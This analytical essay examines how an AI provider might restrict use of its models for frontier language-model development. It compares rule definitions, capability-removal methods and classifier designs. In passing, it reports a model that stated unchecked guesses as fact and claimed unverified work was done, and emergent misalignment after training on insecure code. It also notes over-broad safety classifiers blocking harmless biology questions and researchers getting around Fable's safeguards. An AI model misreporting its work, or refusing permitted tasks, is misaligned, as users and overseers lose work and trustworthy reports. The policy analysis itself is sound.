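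This would exempt almost everyone, including the travel site and the protein laboratory, but to apply it the provider would need to know how many chips the run will use, how fast they are and how long it will last. Suppose each chip in the 5,000-chip cluster can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100, and achieves 40 percent of that in practice. The cluster then performs 5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months, to reach the threshold. With chips five times as fast, it would take less than four months, and the cloud company could use the same scheduler in either case.

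A compute threshold works badly for anything done before a large training run. Researchers try out ideas on small models first, because mistakes at that scale waste little compute. A start-up may write a kernel, or a contractor may build a training environment, before there is a run to measure.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, so increasingly capable models fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips allow a growing number of ordinary companies to exceed it. A provider could tie the threshold to the largest training run so far, but developers often keep the size of their runs secret.

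### User

Contracts have long included wording that covers companies linked by ownership. OpenAI defines an affiliate as an entity that "controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with" a party to the agreement. A provider could use the same phrase to restrict all organizations that train frontier language models, together with their affiliates. Anthropic already excludes some customers by ownership. In September 2025, it barred organizations that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it does not offer its services, such as China.

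The provider needs to know who the customer is and who owns it, and needs a list of frontier developers. Anthropic requires business customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and how they use its services. A provider can check ownership without reading any code, which customers with confidential projects would welcome.

However, ownership is a poor guide to what a particular request involves. The frontier developer would lose help with its billing page, while the cloud company, the chip start-up and the contractor would keep full access because no frontier developer owns them. The provider could extend the rule to suppliers, but AI companies also buy electricity, catering and payroll software, so the provider would have to check what each supplier provides and would again need a list of activities. Anthropic says that its usage policy does not "categorically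 prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business", so a rule against AI developers as such would depart from its general approach.

### Effect

Defining the restricted use by its effect comes closest to the reason for having a restriction. Such a definition might cover "work that would substantially shorten the time another developer needs to build a more capable general-purpose model". Anthropic applies a similar idea to itself when it asks whether its models have doubled the pace of its AI development.

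Applying this to a customer would require knowing what share of the customer's whole project each task takes up. If a task takes up a share p of a project's time and an agent makes that task s times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / (1 − p + p/s) times faster. Two developers could therefore send the provider identical requests and get very different speedups. If an agent makes kernel writing ten times faster, a developer that spends 5 percent of its project time on kernels speeds up the project by about 5 percent, while one that spends half its time on them speeds it up by about 82 percent.

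The provider would also have to estimate what the customer could have done without its agent. If another agent is nearly as good, a refusal delays the customer very little. Many requests that are each too small to matter can also, together, greatly accelerate AI research.

For these reasons, a rule based on effect is unworkable for individual requests, but effect is a good way to choose what goes on an activity list. A provider could compare its models on many tasks, as Anthropic did with its training-speedup test, and restrict only the tasks where its best model gives much more help than the fallback would.

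### Results for the eight cases

In the table, the provider knows all the facts given above. "Activity" means Anthropic's current examples, read literally, with the start-up's chip counted as non-standard. "Purpose" means building a competing model or supporting someone who is.

| Case | Right answer | Activity | Purpose | Scale | User | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing page | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Restrict | Allow |
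| Travel reranker | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Cluster scheduler | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | Unclear | Allow | Unclear |
| Attention kernel | Restrict | Restrict | Unclear | Allow | Allow | Unclear |
| Training environment | Restrict | Allow | Restrict | Allow | Allow | Unclear |
| Protein language model | Allow | Restrict | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Interpretability study | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Unclear |
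| Test harness | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Correct answers | | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

A provider with no restriction would get five of the eight right, so only activity and purpose do better. The kernel is unclear under purpose because a company that sells chips to many buyers may not know what each will train. The interpretability study is unclear under effect because a better understanding of how models work sometimes helps people build stronger ones.

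The scores depend heavily on the assumed facts. If frontier developers wrote the scheduler, kernel and training environment themselves, the user definition would get seven cases right and fail only on the billing page. The purpose definition does well here because the table assumes the provider knows facts that it would normally have to learn from the customer. If the cloud company and the contractor hid what their work was for, the purpose definition would also drop to five.

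### Combining the definitions

Classifying uses by activity leads to different mistakes from classifying them by purpose, so a provider can use one to correct the other. It would add training environments for coding agents to the activity list, then restrict anything on the list unless the user could show that the work was for something other than a frontier language model. The protein laboratory could easily show this. The cloud company, the contractor and the chip start-up, which plans to sell to frontier developers, could not honestly do so. The provider would then get all eight cases right. However, it would have adjusted the list to fit one of them, so it should expect some mistakes on new cases.

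Because the list is checked before purpose, the travel site, the bank and the company with the billing page would never have to explain themselves. Nothing they ask for is on the list. Only people doing listed work would have to give evidence of its purpose. That requires some form of verified access, in which the provider checks users' identity and purpose before exempting them. Scale and ownership would be useful evidence at this point. A university that rents a few hundred chips has a believable case for an exemption, while a new company with unknown owners and 50,000 chips would need to provide more evidence.

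Defining the restricted use by both activity and ownership works less well. If the provider restricted listed work only when a frontier developer or its affiliate asked for it, it would allow work on the scheduler, the kernel and the training environment, because independent companies write all three. Frontier developers could avoid the restriction by hiring contractors.

Every exemption gives dishonest users another way to evade the restriction. If a classifier catches 80 percent of restricted work and users obtain exemptions for a fifth of that work by lying, the provider stops only 64 percent. The provider can reduce this loss by asking for better evidence, but honest users would then have to supply it too.

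Some work that contributes to frontier AI development is better left off the list of restricted uses. A frontier developer might use a test harness to score each saved version of its model during training and help decide what to try next. But the harness's code would look much like the bank's, and far more organizations compare chatbots than train frontier models. Restricting test harnesses would inconvenience all the organizations comparing chatbots to slow down a few developers, who could write a harness without much help anyway.

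### Whether to publish the definition

A published definition lets customers plan. A start-up designing a chip needs to know whether Fable will help with its kernels before it builds a development schedule around the model. The commercial terms give Anthropic's customers 30 days' notice of most changes, but the examples of restricted work are on a help page, outside those terms. A customer could therefore keep up with every change to its contract and still lose help it relied on.

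A published definition also lets outsiders check the provider's claims. mkotlikov complained that Anthropic wrote the definition, trained the classifier and measured its reach, without publishing the definition or allowing an independent audit. Part of this complaint no longer applies, because users can now see when the classifier blocks them. Researchers could send Fable ordinary machine learning tasks and count the blocks, but without a full definition they could not tell which blocks were mistakes.

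A vague definition leaves people to guess what the provider is trying to do. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* inferred, "reading between the lines", that Anthropic was worried about rivals, especially in China, although Anthropic's list of activities mentions neither rivals nor China.

There are some good reasons to keep the rule vague. A developer who knows the exact rule can stay just inside it, for example by planning a run slightly below a compute threshold. A provider may also need to respond to a new technique before it has time to write a careful definition. But vagueness gives little protection against a well-funded developer, who can find the line by probing. It does more to discourage small companies, which may avoid permitted work because they cannot afford to probe.

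A provider can publish the rule while keeping the details of its classifier secret, much as a tax authority publishes the tax code but not the signs that prompt an audit. Anthropic already distinguishes the rule from the classifier when it says that a block does not by itself indicate a violation of its usage policy. But customers still lack a fuller statement of the rule. Anthropic could provide one on a page about frontier LLM development, modeled on its help article about training with Claude's outputs, which lists both permitted and prohibited uses. The page could include cases like the eight above, with the reason for each answer and the date Anthropic last reviewed it.

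## Weakening a model at AI research while keeping it good at coding

Each of the definitions above requires someone to judge a request or a customer. A provider could avoid this by making the model worse at AI research no matter who uses it. The provider would then need no classifier, would not have to read confidential code, and could even let recipients run the model on their own machines. But the model could also become less helpful for the interpretability study and the travel site's reranker, as well as for the frontier developer's kernel, so the method has to remove a narrow skill and leave related skills intact.

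### Four methods and their side effects

The most thorough method is to keep the model from learning the skill. Before training, the provider searches its documents for telltale terms, runs a small classifier on the matches, and removes those it flags as relevant. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with text about biological threats and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on what remained. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge and did no worse on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens of biothreat text. However, they could still use the information when the researchers put it in the prompt.

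That exception matters more for a coding agent, which spends much of its time reading files. A developer could save a few papers on distributed training in the project folder. Much of the skill also comes from general practice in debugging and measuring performance, so there may be no distinct set of documents to remove. Whenever the provider revised its list of restricted techniques, it would have to train the model again from the start.

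Unlearning tries to remove a skill from a finished model. The provider collects "forget" texts, which cover the unwanted skill, and "retain" texts, which cover everything else. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, adjusted the model to minimize

‖h(x) − c·u‖² averaged over forget texts + α · ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² averaged over retain texts.

Here h(x) is the model's internal activity at one layer when it reads text x, and h₀(x) is the original model's activity at that layer. The first term pushes the activity on forget texts toward a random direction u, scaled by c, which disrupts the information later layers would have used. The second term keeps the activity on retain texts close to the original, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

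On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, one model's score fell from about 64 percent to 31 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell by only about one point, but that average hid larger losses in related subjects, as the model also lost introductory knowledge of virology and computer security. For AI research, the related skills at risk would be ordinary machine learning, numerical programming and cluster management, which many paying customers need.

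To build a steering vector, the provider runs the model on many requests about distributed training and many ordinary programming requests, then subtracts the average activity on the second group from the average on the first. This gives a direction, v, associated with distributed training. During use, the provider replaces the activity h with h − αv, choosing a larger α for a stronger effect. This method takes little compute and is easy to adjust, but v may also contain features that distributed training shares with ordinary work, such as running a large database. Steering can affect other behavior even when its target seems narrow. Anthropic found that steering Mythos 5 against thinking about how it would be graded also changed how the model communicated in coding tasks.

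The fourth method is a small add-on fine-tune. The provider freezes each large weight matrix W in the model and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, B and A together hold 131,072, or about 0.8 percent as many. The training examples pair AI research requests with weak answers and other requests with normal ones.

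The kind of weak answer a model is trained to give can affect its behavior on unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class. A provider that trained its model to write inferior code for training models without disclosing it would risk a similar result.

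Training the model to decline openly should be safer, but the model then has to recognize research requests, which is the judgment the provider hoped to avoid. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Anthropic likewise applied steering and fine-tuning only to requests that a classifier had flagged.

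All four methods also can work only where research tasks look different to the model from ordinary software engineering or require different skills. If a search company and a frontier developer send the same deduplication code, no change to the model can make it help the search company but fail the developer, because a model can respond only to what it receives.

### How closely research skill follows coding skill

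Anthropic's test suite suggests AI research and coding require similar skills. The Fable 5 system card compares three models on five tasks, four of them related to AI research or machine learning. The fifth, writing a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run), is traditional software engineering.

| Task | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
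| Speed up a chip-level routine | 372× | 399× | 431× |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 51× | 61× | 70× |
| Forecast a time series (error, lower is better) | 4.78 | 4.55 | 4.51 |
| Train a controller for a four-legged robot | 24.7 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Write a compiler (complex tests passed) | 70.4% | 77.2% | 85.3% |

The models rank in the same order on the compiler task as on three of the four machine learning tasks. The order differs only on the robot task. Three related models from one company are too few to establish a general rule, but we would expect this pattern if a single skill drove most of the scores.

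The clearest exception also comes from the language-model training task, which Anthropic reran in June because differences between processors had distorted earlier results. In the rerun, Opus 4.8 averaged about 33 times, well below the 51 times of its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Yet both models lie on the same upward trend in Anthropic's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks. A model can therefore do much worse on a research task without a matching drop in general ability.

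Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor because it typically stopped after one round of follow-up optimization and treated the result as good enough, although its best attempts came close to its predecessor's best. A provider could encourage a model to stop early on purpose, but a user could get around this by telling the model to continue. Stopping early would presumably also make the model less useful for ordinary software engineering, such as speeding up a video encoder.

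Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested a wider range of skills for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They gave people and models the same tasks and rated each task's difficulty by the time a skilled person took to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in that time, at which it succeeds half the time. On largely software tasks, the horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on newer tasks with checkable answers. It is now doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization, models usually matched or beat the people METR tested.

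Models did worse where success depended on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

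This gap doesn't give a provider the separation it needs, because it divides checkable work from work that requires judgment, and most of the engineering in AI research is checkable. A provider that removed research judgment would be removing something its models largely lack. Anthropic's internal measures in June likewise showed that AI was speeding up the company's work mostly in "engineering execution rather than research judgment."

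AI research is not uniformly harder for agents than other programming. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI figures on tasks from its own researchers. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. They completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Checking training runs is specific to AI development, while companies that only run models also write inference code, so the agents did better at work a provider would want to restrict than at work it would want to keep available.

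Most of the mistakes that keep Mythos 5 from replacing researchers are also not specific to research. Anthropic reviewed 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished version by its staff. In 41 of them the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it was not. In one case it declared a software release healthy after searching for only one type of error, while 77,000 errors of another type accumulated. In another it said it had verified a revenue report "end-to-end" without running it, and the report failed when the user first tried it. Business customers would want Anthropic to fix these faults, and fixing them would also make the model better at AI research.

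### What laboratories' thresholds measure

AI companies already have formal thresholds for automated AI research. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that applied to Mythos 5, a model met the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI had dramatically accelerated AI progress. OpenAI's policy has a category called AI Self-Improvement, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the category's "High" level.

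These thresholds are based on how capable a model is, or how fast a company is progressing with its help, and they determine what precautions the company takes. They do not determine whether a particular request is AI research, because models both above and below a threshold can write billing pages and distributed training programs. A provider could use a threshold to decide when to begin restricting AI research use, but it would still need a definition of what to restrict.

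Even as measures of capability, the thresholds are hard to apply. Anthropic used to rely on its suite of research tasks to show that a model was not dangerous, because a model that failed them could not be accelerating research much. Mythos 5 exceeded the human benchmarks on all but one, so Anthropic can no longer use the suite this way. METR tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not find an upper limit to its ability. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices on an open-ended research task.

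METR had already found that Anthropic's February *Risk Report* did not adequately support its conclusion that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few participants and overly coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. It still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

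In June, Anthropic estimated that AI's effect was well short of a sustained doubling of its pace. Under its current policy, in force since July, the company meets the acceleration threshold if it reaches twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much and AI research automation plausibly explains the increase. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate has a wide range, from about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it already has.

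Outsiders cannot tell from the assessment which of the model's skills matter most. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. A provider trying to weaken the right skills would need this kind of information.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, offers a way to estimate how much weakening would be needed. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as algorithms, so doubling the overall pace of progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of improvement grows with the square root of labor, so AI would have to multiply researchers' effective labor by about four to nine. She puts today's figure nearer ten because new ideas become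 harder to find.

Under the same square-root relationship, halving researchers' effective labor would slow algorithmic improvement by only about 29 percent, since √0.5 is about 0.71. This estimate comes from a very simple model with uncertain inputs, but it suggests that modestly weakening an AI's research skill would not slow a frontier developer much.

### What would show that the skills can be separated

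A convincing experiment would take two copies of one strong model and apply the weakening method to only one. Researchers would then give both copies pairs of tasks that need similar engineering, such as speeding up a language-model training program and a video encoder, or scheduling training jobs and weather simulations. The skills would be separable if the treated copy did much worse than the untreated copy on the AI task in each pair and about as well on the other task.

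A reasonable target for Fable would be to lower its training speedup from about 70 times to 33 times, matching Opus 4.8, the original fallback, while keeping its SWE-bench Pro score near 80 percent. The tests should also include permitted machine learning work, such as the travel site's reranker, because ordinary coding benchmarks could miss a loss of ability in that work.

The weakness would have to persist when users supplied research papers, described the training program as a generic calculation, or told the model to keep trying. If a recipient held the model's parameters, the weakness would also have to survive further training. The researchers should also try the model on real projects, since benchmarks can mislead. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own work.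 At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

None of the results above meets this standard. The biology experiments show that developers can remove a body of knowledge with little loss of general ability, but the facts removed were ones that few other tasks require, and unlearning still damaged related subjects. Opus 4.8 did much worse on one research task, but its best attempts show that it still had the ability. Anthropic came closest to running the experiment when it built the hidden safeguard for Fable, but the system card gives no scores for AI research and ordinary coding with and without that safeguard.

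## Detecting research use from the request

A provider has no proven way to remove a model's research skill while leaving its coding skill intact, so it has to decide which requests the full model should answer. Anthropic uses classifiers to decide. Its most detailed papers on them cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it based its cybersecurity classifiers on the same design. It has published much less about its classifier for frontier LLM development, which may work differently in some ways.

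### What the provider can read

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's original system, which used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first, then checks the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. This helps because an answer can look harmless without its prompt. For example, "Set it to 8" might answer a question about how many chips should share each layer of a language model.

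A coding session can become very long because every tool call adds to its history. After thirty rounds, the classifier's input may contain one sentence from the user, a dozen files, several error messages and the agent's edits.

Suppose the university laboratory with the protein language model tells the agent only that its job hangs at step 4,000. The agent prints the log, the launch script and the code that passes data between chips. From these, the provider can tell that the job is a training run on several hundred chips, but perhaps not that the model is trained on protein sequences. That information is in the data loader, which the agent has no reason to open if the fault is elsewhere. The provider would then see much the same text as it would from a frontier developer with the same fault.

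Some projects contain a file of standing instructions for coding agents. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports about 110,000 files named CLAUDE.md, the version for Claude Code, on GitHub in October 2025. Such a file may explain what the project is for, which would make it some of the best evidence of purpose in the session. But the user writes the file and can describe the project however they like.

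### From a cheap screen to a decision

Running a second language model over every word would be expensive, so Anthropic starts with a linear probe. As a model processes each token, it computes thousands of numbers at each of its layers. The probe multiplies these numbers by weights it learned in training and adds them up:

z = w · ψ + b

Here ψ is the model's internal activity at that token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and a high z means the activity resembles the model's activity on restricted examples. The model has already computed ψ, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

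Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, even if most of it is harmless. Two adjustments keep the probe from learning to flag the harmless parts. Training averages the probe's score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word cannot trigger a flag, and gives the most weight to the passages the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. Coding sessions need this kind of treatment because a session might begin with an hour of repairing tests and only later turn to splitting a model across chips.

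If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic built by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the second classifier's. If the probe gave 2 and the second classifier gave −3, the final score would be 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, which is below a cutoff of zero, so the model would answer. Averaging helps because the probe and the second classifier tend to make different mistakes.

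*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with two thresholds, in which a more expensive language model classifies the cases that fall between them. Moving the thresholds closer together saves money, but the probe alone then classifies more of the cases.

Anthropic ran its system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic to a second classifier, which cleared more than 99 percent of that share. The complete system would have refused 0.05 percent of all traffic. The probe can therefore flag many harmless exchanges without bothering users.

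The 2025 system added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. The new one needs 3.5 percent as much computing as Anthropic's later version of that system, which suggests that it adds around 1 percent. It is less clear whether the new system refuses less often. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent measured in 2025 on 5,000 conversations. However, they also report that the later version of the old design refused only 0.073 percent of production traffic, and that a two-stage system without the probe refused 0.036 percent, so the probe did not make refusals rarer. It did make the system harder to fool and greatly reduce the computing needed.

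Cost should not prevent a provider from screening for AI research in the same way. If a fifth of coding traffic involved machine learning and the probe escalated all of it, the second classifier would process 3.6 times as much text as in Anthropic's trial, which would raise the system's cost to about 13 percent of the older design's. Long coding sessions would raise the cost further, but the harder problem is deciding what the second classifier should do with the text it receives.

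An AI provider can respond to a flagged request without refusing it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions to steer the model's response when a classifier detects possible spam or malware, and stopping the response entirely in a narrow set of cases. In Anthropic's apps, an Opus model now answers requests flagged as frontier LLM development.

The timing of the decision also matters. In its June system card, Anthropic reported running Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards on 410 attempts to build working attacks on browser software. The safeguards flagged 407, but only after an average of 27 turns. That delay may be tolerable for an attack, which is of limited use until it works. But a frontier developer could get something useful in 27 turns, such as the cause of a crash, and would keep it even if the classifier then ended the session.

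### Signals of research and their innocent sources

A provider could train its second classifier to look for things that often appear when people build language models, though all of them appear in other projects too.

| Signal | Why it suggests frontier LLM development | Innocent source |
|---|---|---|
| Training framework, a software library for training neural networks | Language model developers use one for almost every run | A travel site training its reranker |
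| Parallelism settings, which divide a model or its data among chips | The largest models do not fit on one chip | A hospital running a large open model on its own server |
| Chip-level code | Small speedups save a great deal on a long run | A biology laboratory speeding up a model of DNA |
| Loss curve, a record of a model's error during training | Engineers watch it to see whether a run is healthy | A retailer training a sales forecast |
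| Data mixture, the shares of web text, code and books in the training data | The mixture affects what a language model can do | A small language model for the energy industry |

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September 2026 launch announcement, gives several examples of work that could be mistaken for AI research. Fable 5.1 trained a neural network on old radar images to map a third of Venus, which would normally involve a training framework and a loss curve. Mythos 5.1 wrote chip-level routines that made seven open models of proteins and DNA run up to 2.5 times as fast. One of them, Evo 2, has 40 billion parameters, more than many language models, so a model's large size does not show that the work concerns language.

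The values in a file are often more informative than the kind of file. Suppose a launch script makes 256 copies of a model, divides each copy into 4 groups of layers, and splits each group across 8 chips. The run needs 256 × 4 × 8 = 8,192 chips, which few organizations outside frontier development could afford. With one copy and one group, the same script needs 8 chips and could belong to almost anyone. However, engineers usually test a script on a few chips first and may enter the larger numbers outside the session, where the provider can't see them.

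Some details in a request are evidence that it is not frontier development. A protein model needs a vocabulary of only a few dozen symbols, mostly letters for amino acids, while a large language model typically has tens of thousands of tokens or more. A classifier that checked only for suspicious features would miss this small vocabulary, which is the most useful fact about the protein laboratory.

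Several signals together may be weaker evidence than they seem. To use invented numbers, suppose a training framework appears in every session of frontier model training but in only 5 percent of other coding sessions. Finding one multiplies the odds of frontier training by 20 (100 divided by 5). If 60 percent of sessions with a framework also contain a loss curve, whatever the model is for, finding the curve as well leaves the odds unchanged. A classifier that treated a framework, a loss curve and a graphics chip as three independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident that anyone training a neural network was training a frontier model. By contrast, a setting for more than 1,000 chips would multiply the odds by another 100 if it appeared in 30 percent of the frontier sessions and 0.3 percent of the other sessions that used a framework.

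A developer can also divide a large project into tasks that each look like ordinary programming.

### Errors in biology and cybersecurity

Anthropic has not published error rates for its classifier for frontier LLM development, so the closest evidence comes from other fields where the same knowledge has good and bad uses. In biology, a provider may accept many false positives at first. For example, the day after Fable 5's release, Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and the question went to the weaker model.

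In June, an outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, ran Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard academic benchmark. Anthropic's safeguards blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
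| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

The test used only the first 15 questions in each subject, so the rates are rough, and the difference between school biology and virology could easily be due to chance. The overall figure of 36 percent depends on the choice of subjects and is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary traffic. But the blocks were clearly concentrated in the life sciences and chemistry, and even a question about natural selection in giraffes was blocked. No computer security questions were blocked, but they were all exam questions, so the result does not show how the classifier treated code.

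Anthropic intended to block nearly all biology when it launched Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a broad classifier let the company release the model weeks or months earlier than a precise one would have. After the launch, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate permitted from restricted content, and described harmless uses in detail. They consulted experts, produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the August 7 update reduced biology fallbacks to Opus 5 by about 85 percent, though the classifier still sent virology, toxicology and molecular design requests there.

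That reduction also gives a rough estimate of the earlier precision. If 85 percent of the old fallbacks were requests Anthropic was willing to let Fable answer by August, then at most 15 percent were correct by the August rules. The true share could be higher if the new classifier misses some dangerous requests the old one caught. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no recall figure.

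Cybersecurity is closer to AI research because both involve reading and writing code. The US government applied export controls to Fable after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it introduced when the model returned on July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Later in July, Anthropic published a four-tier list of cybersecurity uses. It put debugging and secure coding in the benign tier, which the classifier was not supposed to block.

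Anthropic attributes such errors to a deliberate safety margin. It sets the classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that it also catches requests slightly worse than they look. Fable's margin was larger than that of any earlier Anthropic model. A similar margin around frontier LLM development would block some ordinary machine learning requests, since those resemble it most.

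By September, Claude Code users could expect about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with the previous safeguards. Anthropic had begun to allow the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which accounts for part of the reduction, so not all of it reflects a more accurate classifier. Even after this change, Fable 5.1 blocked more defensive coding than Opus 5 did, according to Anthropic's September system card. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent with all its safeguards on, while the less restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent.

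OpenAI expected similar trouble with its Astra model. Kelly, in *Claude Fable 5.1*, quotes a September post in which OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including "tasks in which an agent is running for an extended period." Long sessions give any classifier more chances to make a mistake. If each request had an independent 0.05 percent chance of being wrongly blocked, a session of 100 requests would have a 4.9 percent chance of at least one wrong block. In practice, errors cluster in certain projects, so most long sessions would have none and a few would have many. Interconnects noted that Anthropic reported no fallback in more than 95 percent of sessions at Fable 5's launch, but that average would also not have shown what biologists experienced.

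### What carries over to AI research

The method for improving a classifier should also work for AI research. A provider can write more detailed rules, add harmless examples that resemble restricted ones, and measure errors on those examples separately, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* does with what it calls "hard negatives." For AI research, hard negatives would include protein models, weather simulations on large clusters, and small language models for a single industry. A classifier trained only on frontier development and ordinary web programming would probably detect machine learning in general.

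Anthropic's probe has a related weakness. It flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, perhaps because it responded partly to their subject. This does little harm when a second classifier can correct it. In biology, the second classifier can check for a particular pathogen or a step toward making a weapon. In cybersecurity, it can check for malware or a working attack. These markers narrow the search to a small part of each field, though they are imperfect, since vaccine makers grow dangerous pathogens and security professionals write attacks.

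Frontier LLM development has no comparable marker. The restricted work often consists of debugging, cloud administration and performance engineering, and the first two are on Anthropic's list of benign cybersecurity uses. Nothing in the code is dangerous in itself, and whether a routine is permitted may depend on whether it runs on eight chips or eight thousand.

Cybersecurity offers a useful precedent for judging a request by something visible rather than by its purpose. Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, the form in which software usually reaches customers. Defenders generally have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version, so the type of file is some evidence of who is asking. Anthropic accepts that this blocks some people with good reasons to examine compiled programs. The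 number of chips in a launch script could be a similar signal for AI research, although a developer can leave out the number much more easily than an attacker can obtain missing source code.

A classifier, like the model itself, cannot tell identical requests apart. Suppose 100 sessions contain essentially identical text and frontier developers sent 30 of them. If the classifier blocks all 100, it produces 70 false positives, and if it allows them all, it misses 30 restricted uses. Only information from outside the session, such as the account's history, could separate the two groups. Anthropic likewise says that legitimate and harmful uses of high-risk cybersecurity work are distinguished by who is doing the work and under what authorization.

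### Sorting code by field

There seems to be no public figure for how accurately software can separate AI research from other coding sessions. Most research on coding agents has been about other questions. Robbes and colleagues developed rules for finding GitHub projects that use agents, based on file names, commit authors, and labels, and estimated that 15 to 20 percent of projects had adopted agents to some extent. These rules can show that Claude Code worked on a project, but not whether the project was AI research or ordinary software.

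Other studies sort the work by type of task. Robbes and colleagues cite one that examined 467 traces of ChatGPT use on GitHub and identified 45 kinds of software engineering task, such as implementing features and writing documentation. Those categories don't separate AI research from ordinary software engineering, because people write documentation for both training systems and payroll systems. OpenAI sorted its researchers' agent output into types of AI research, but everyone in the sample already worked at a company that builds frontier models.

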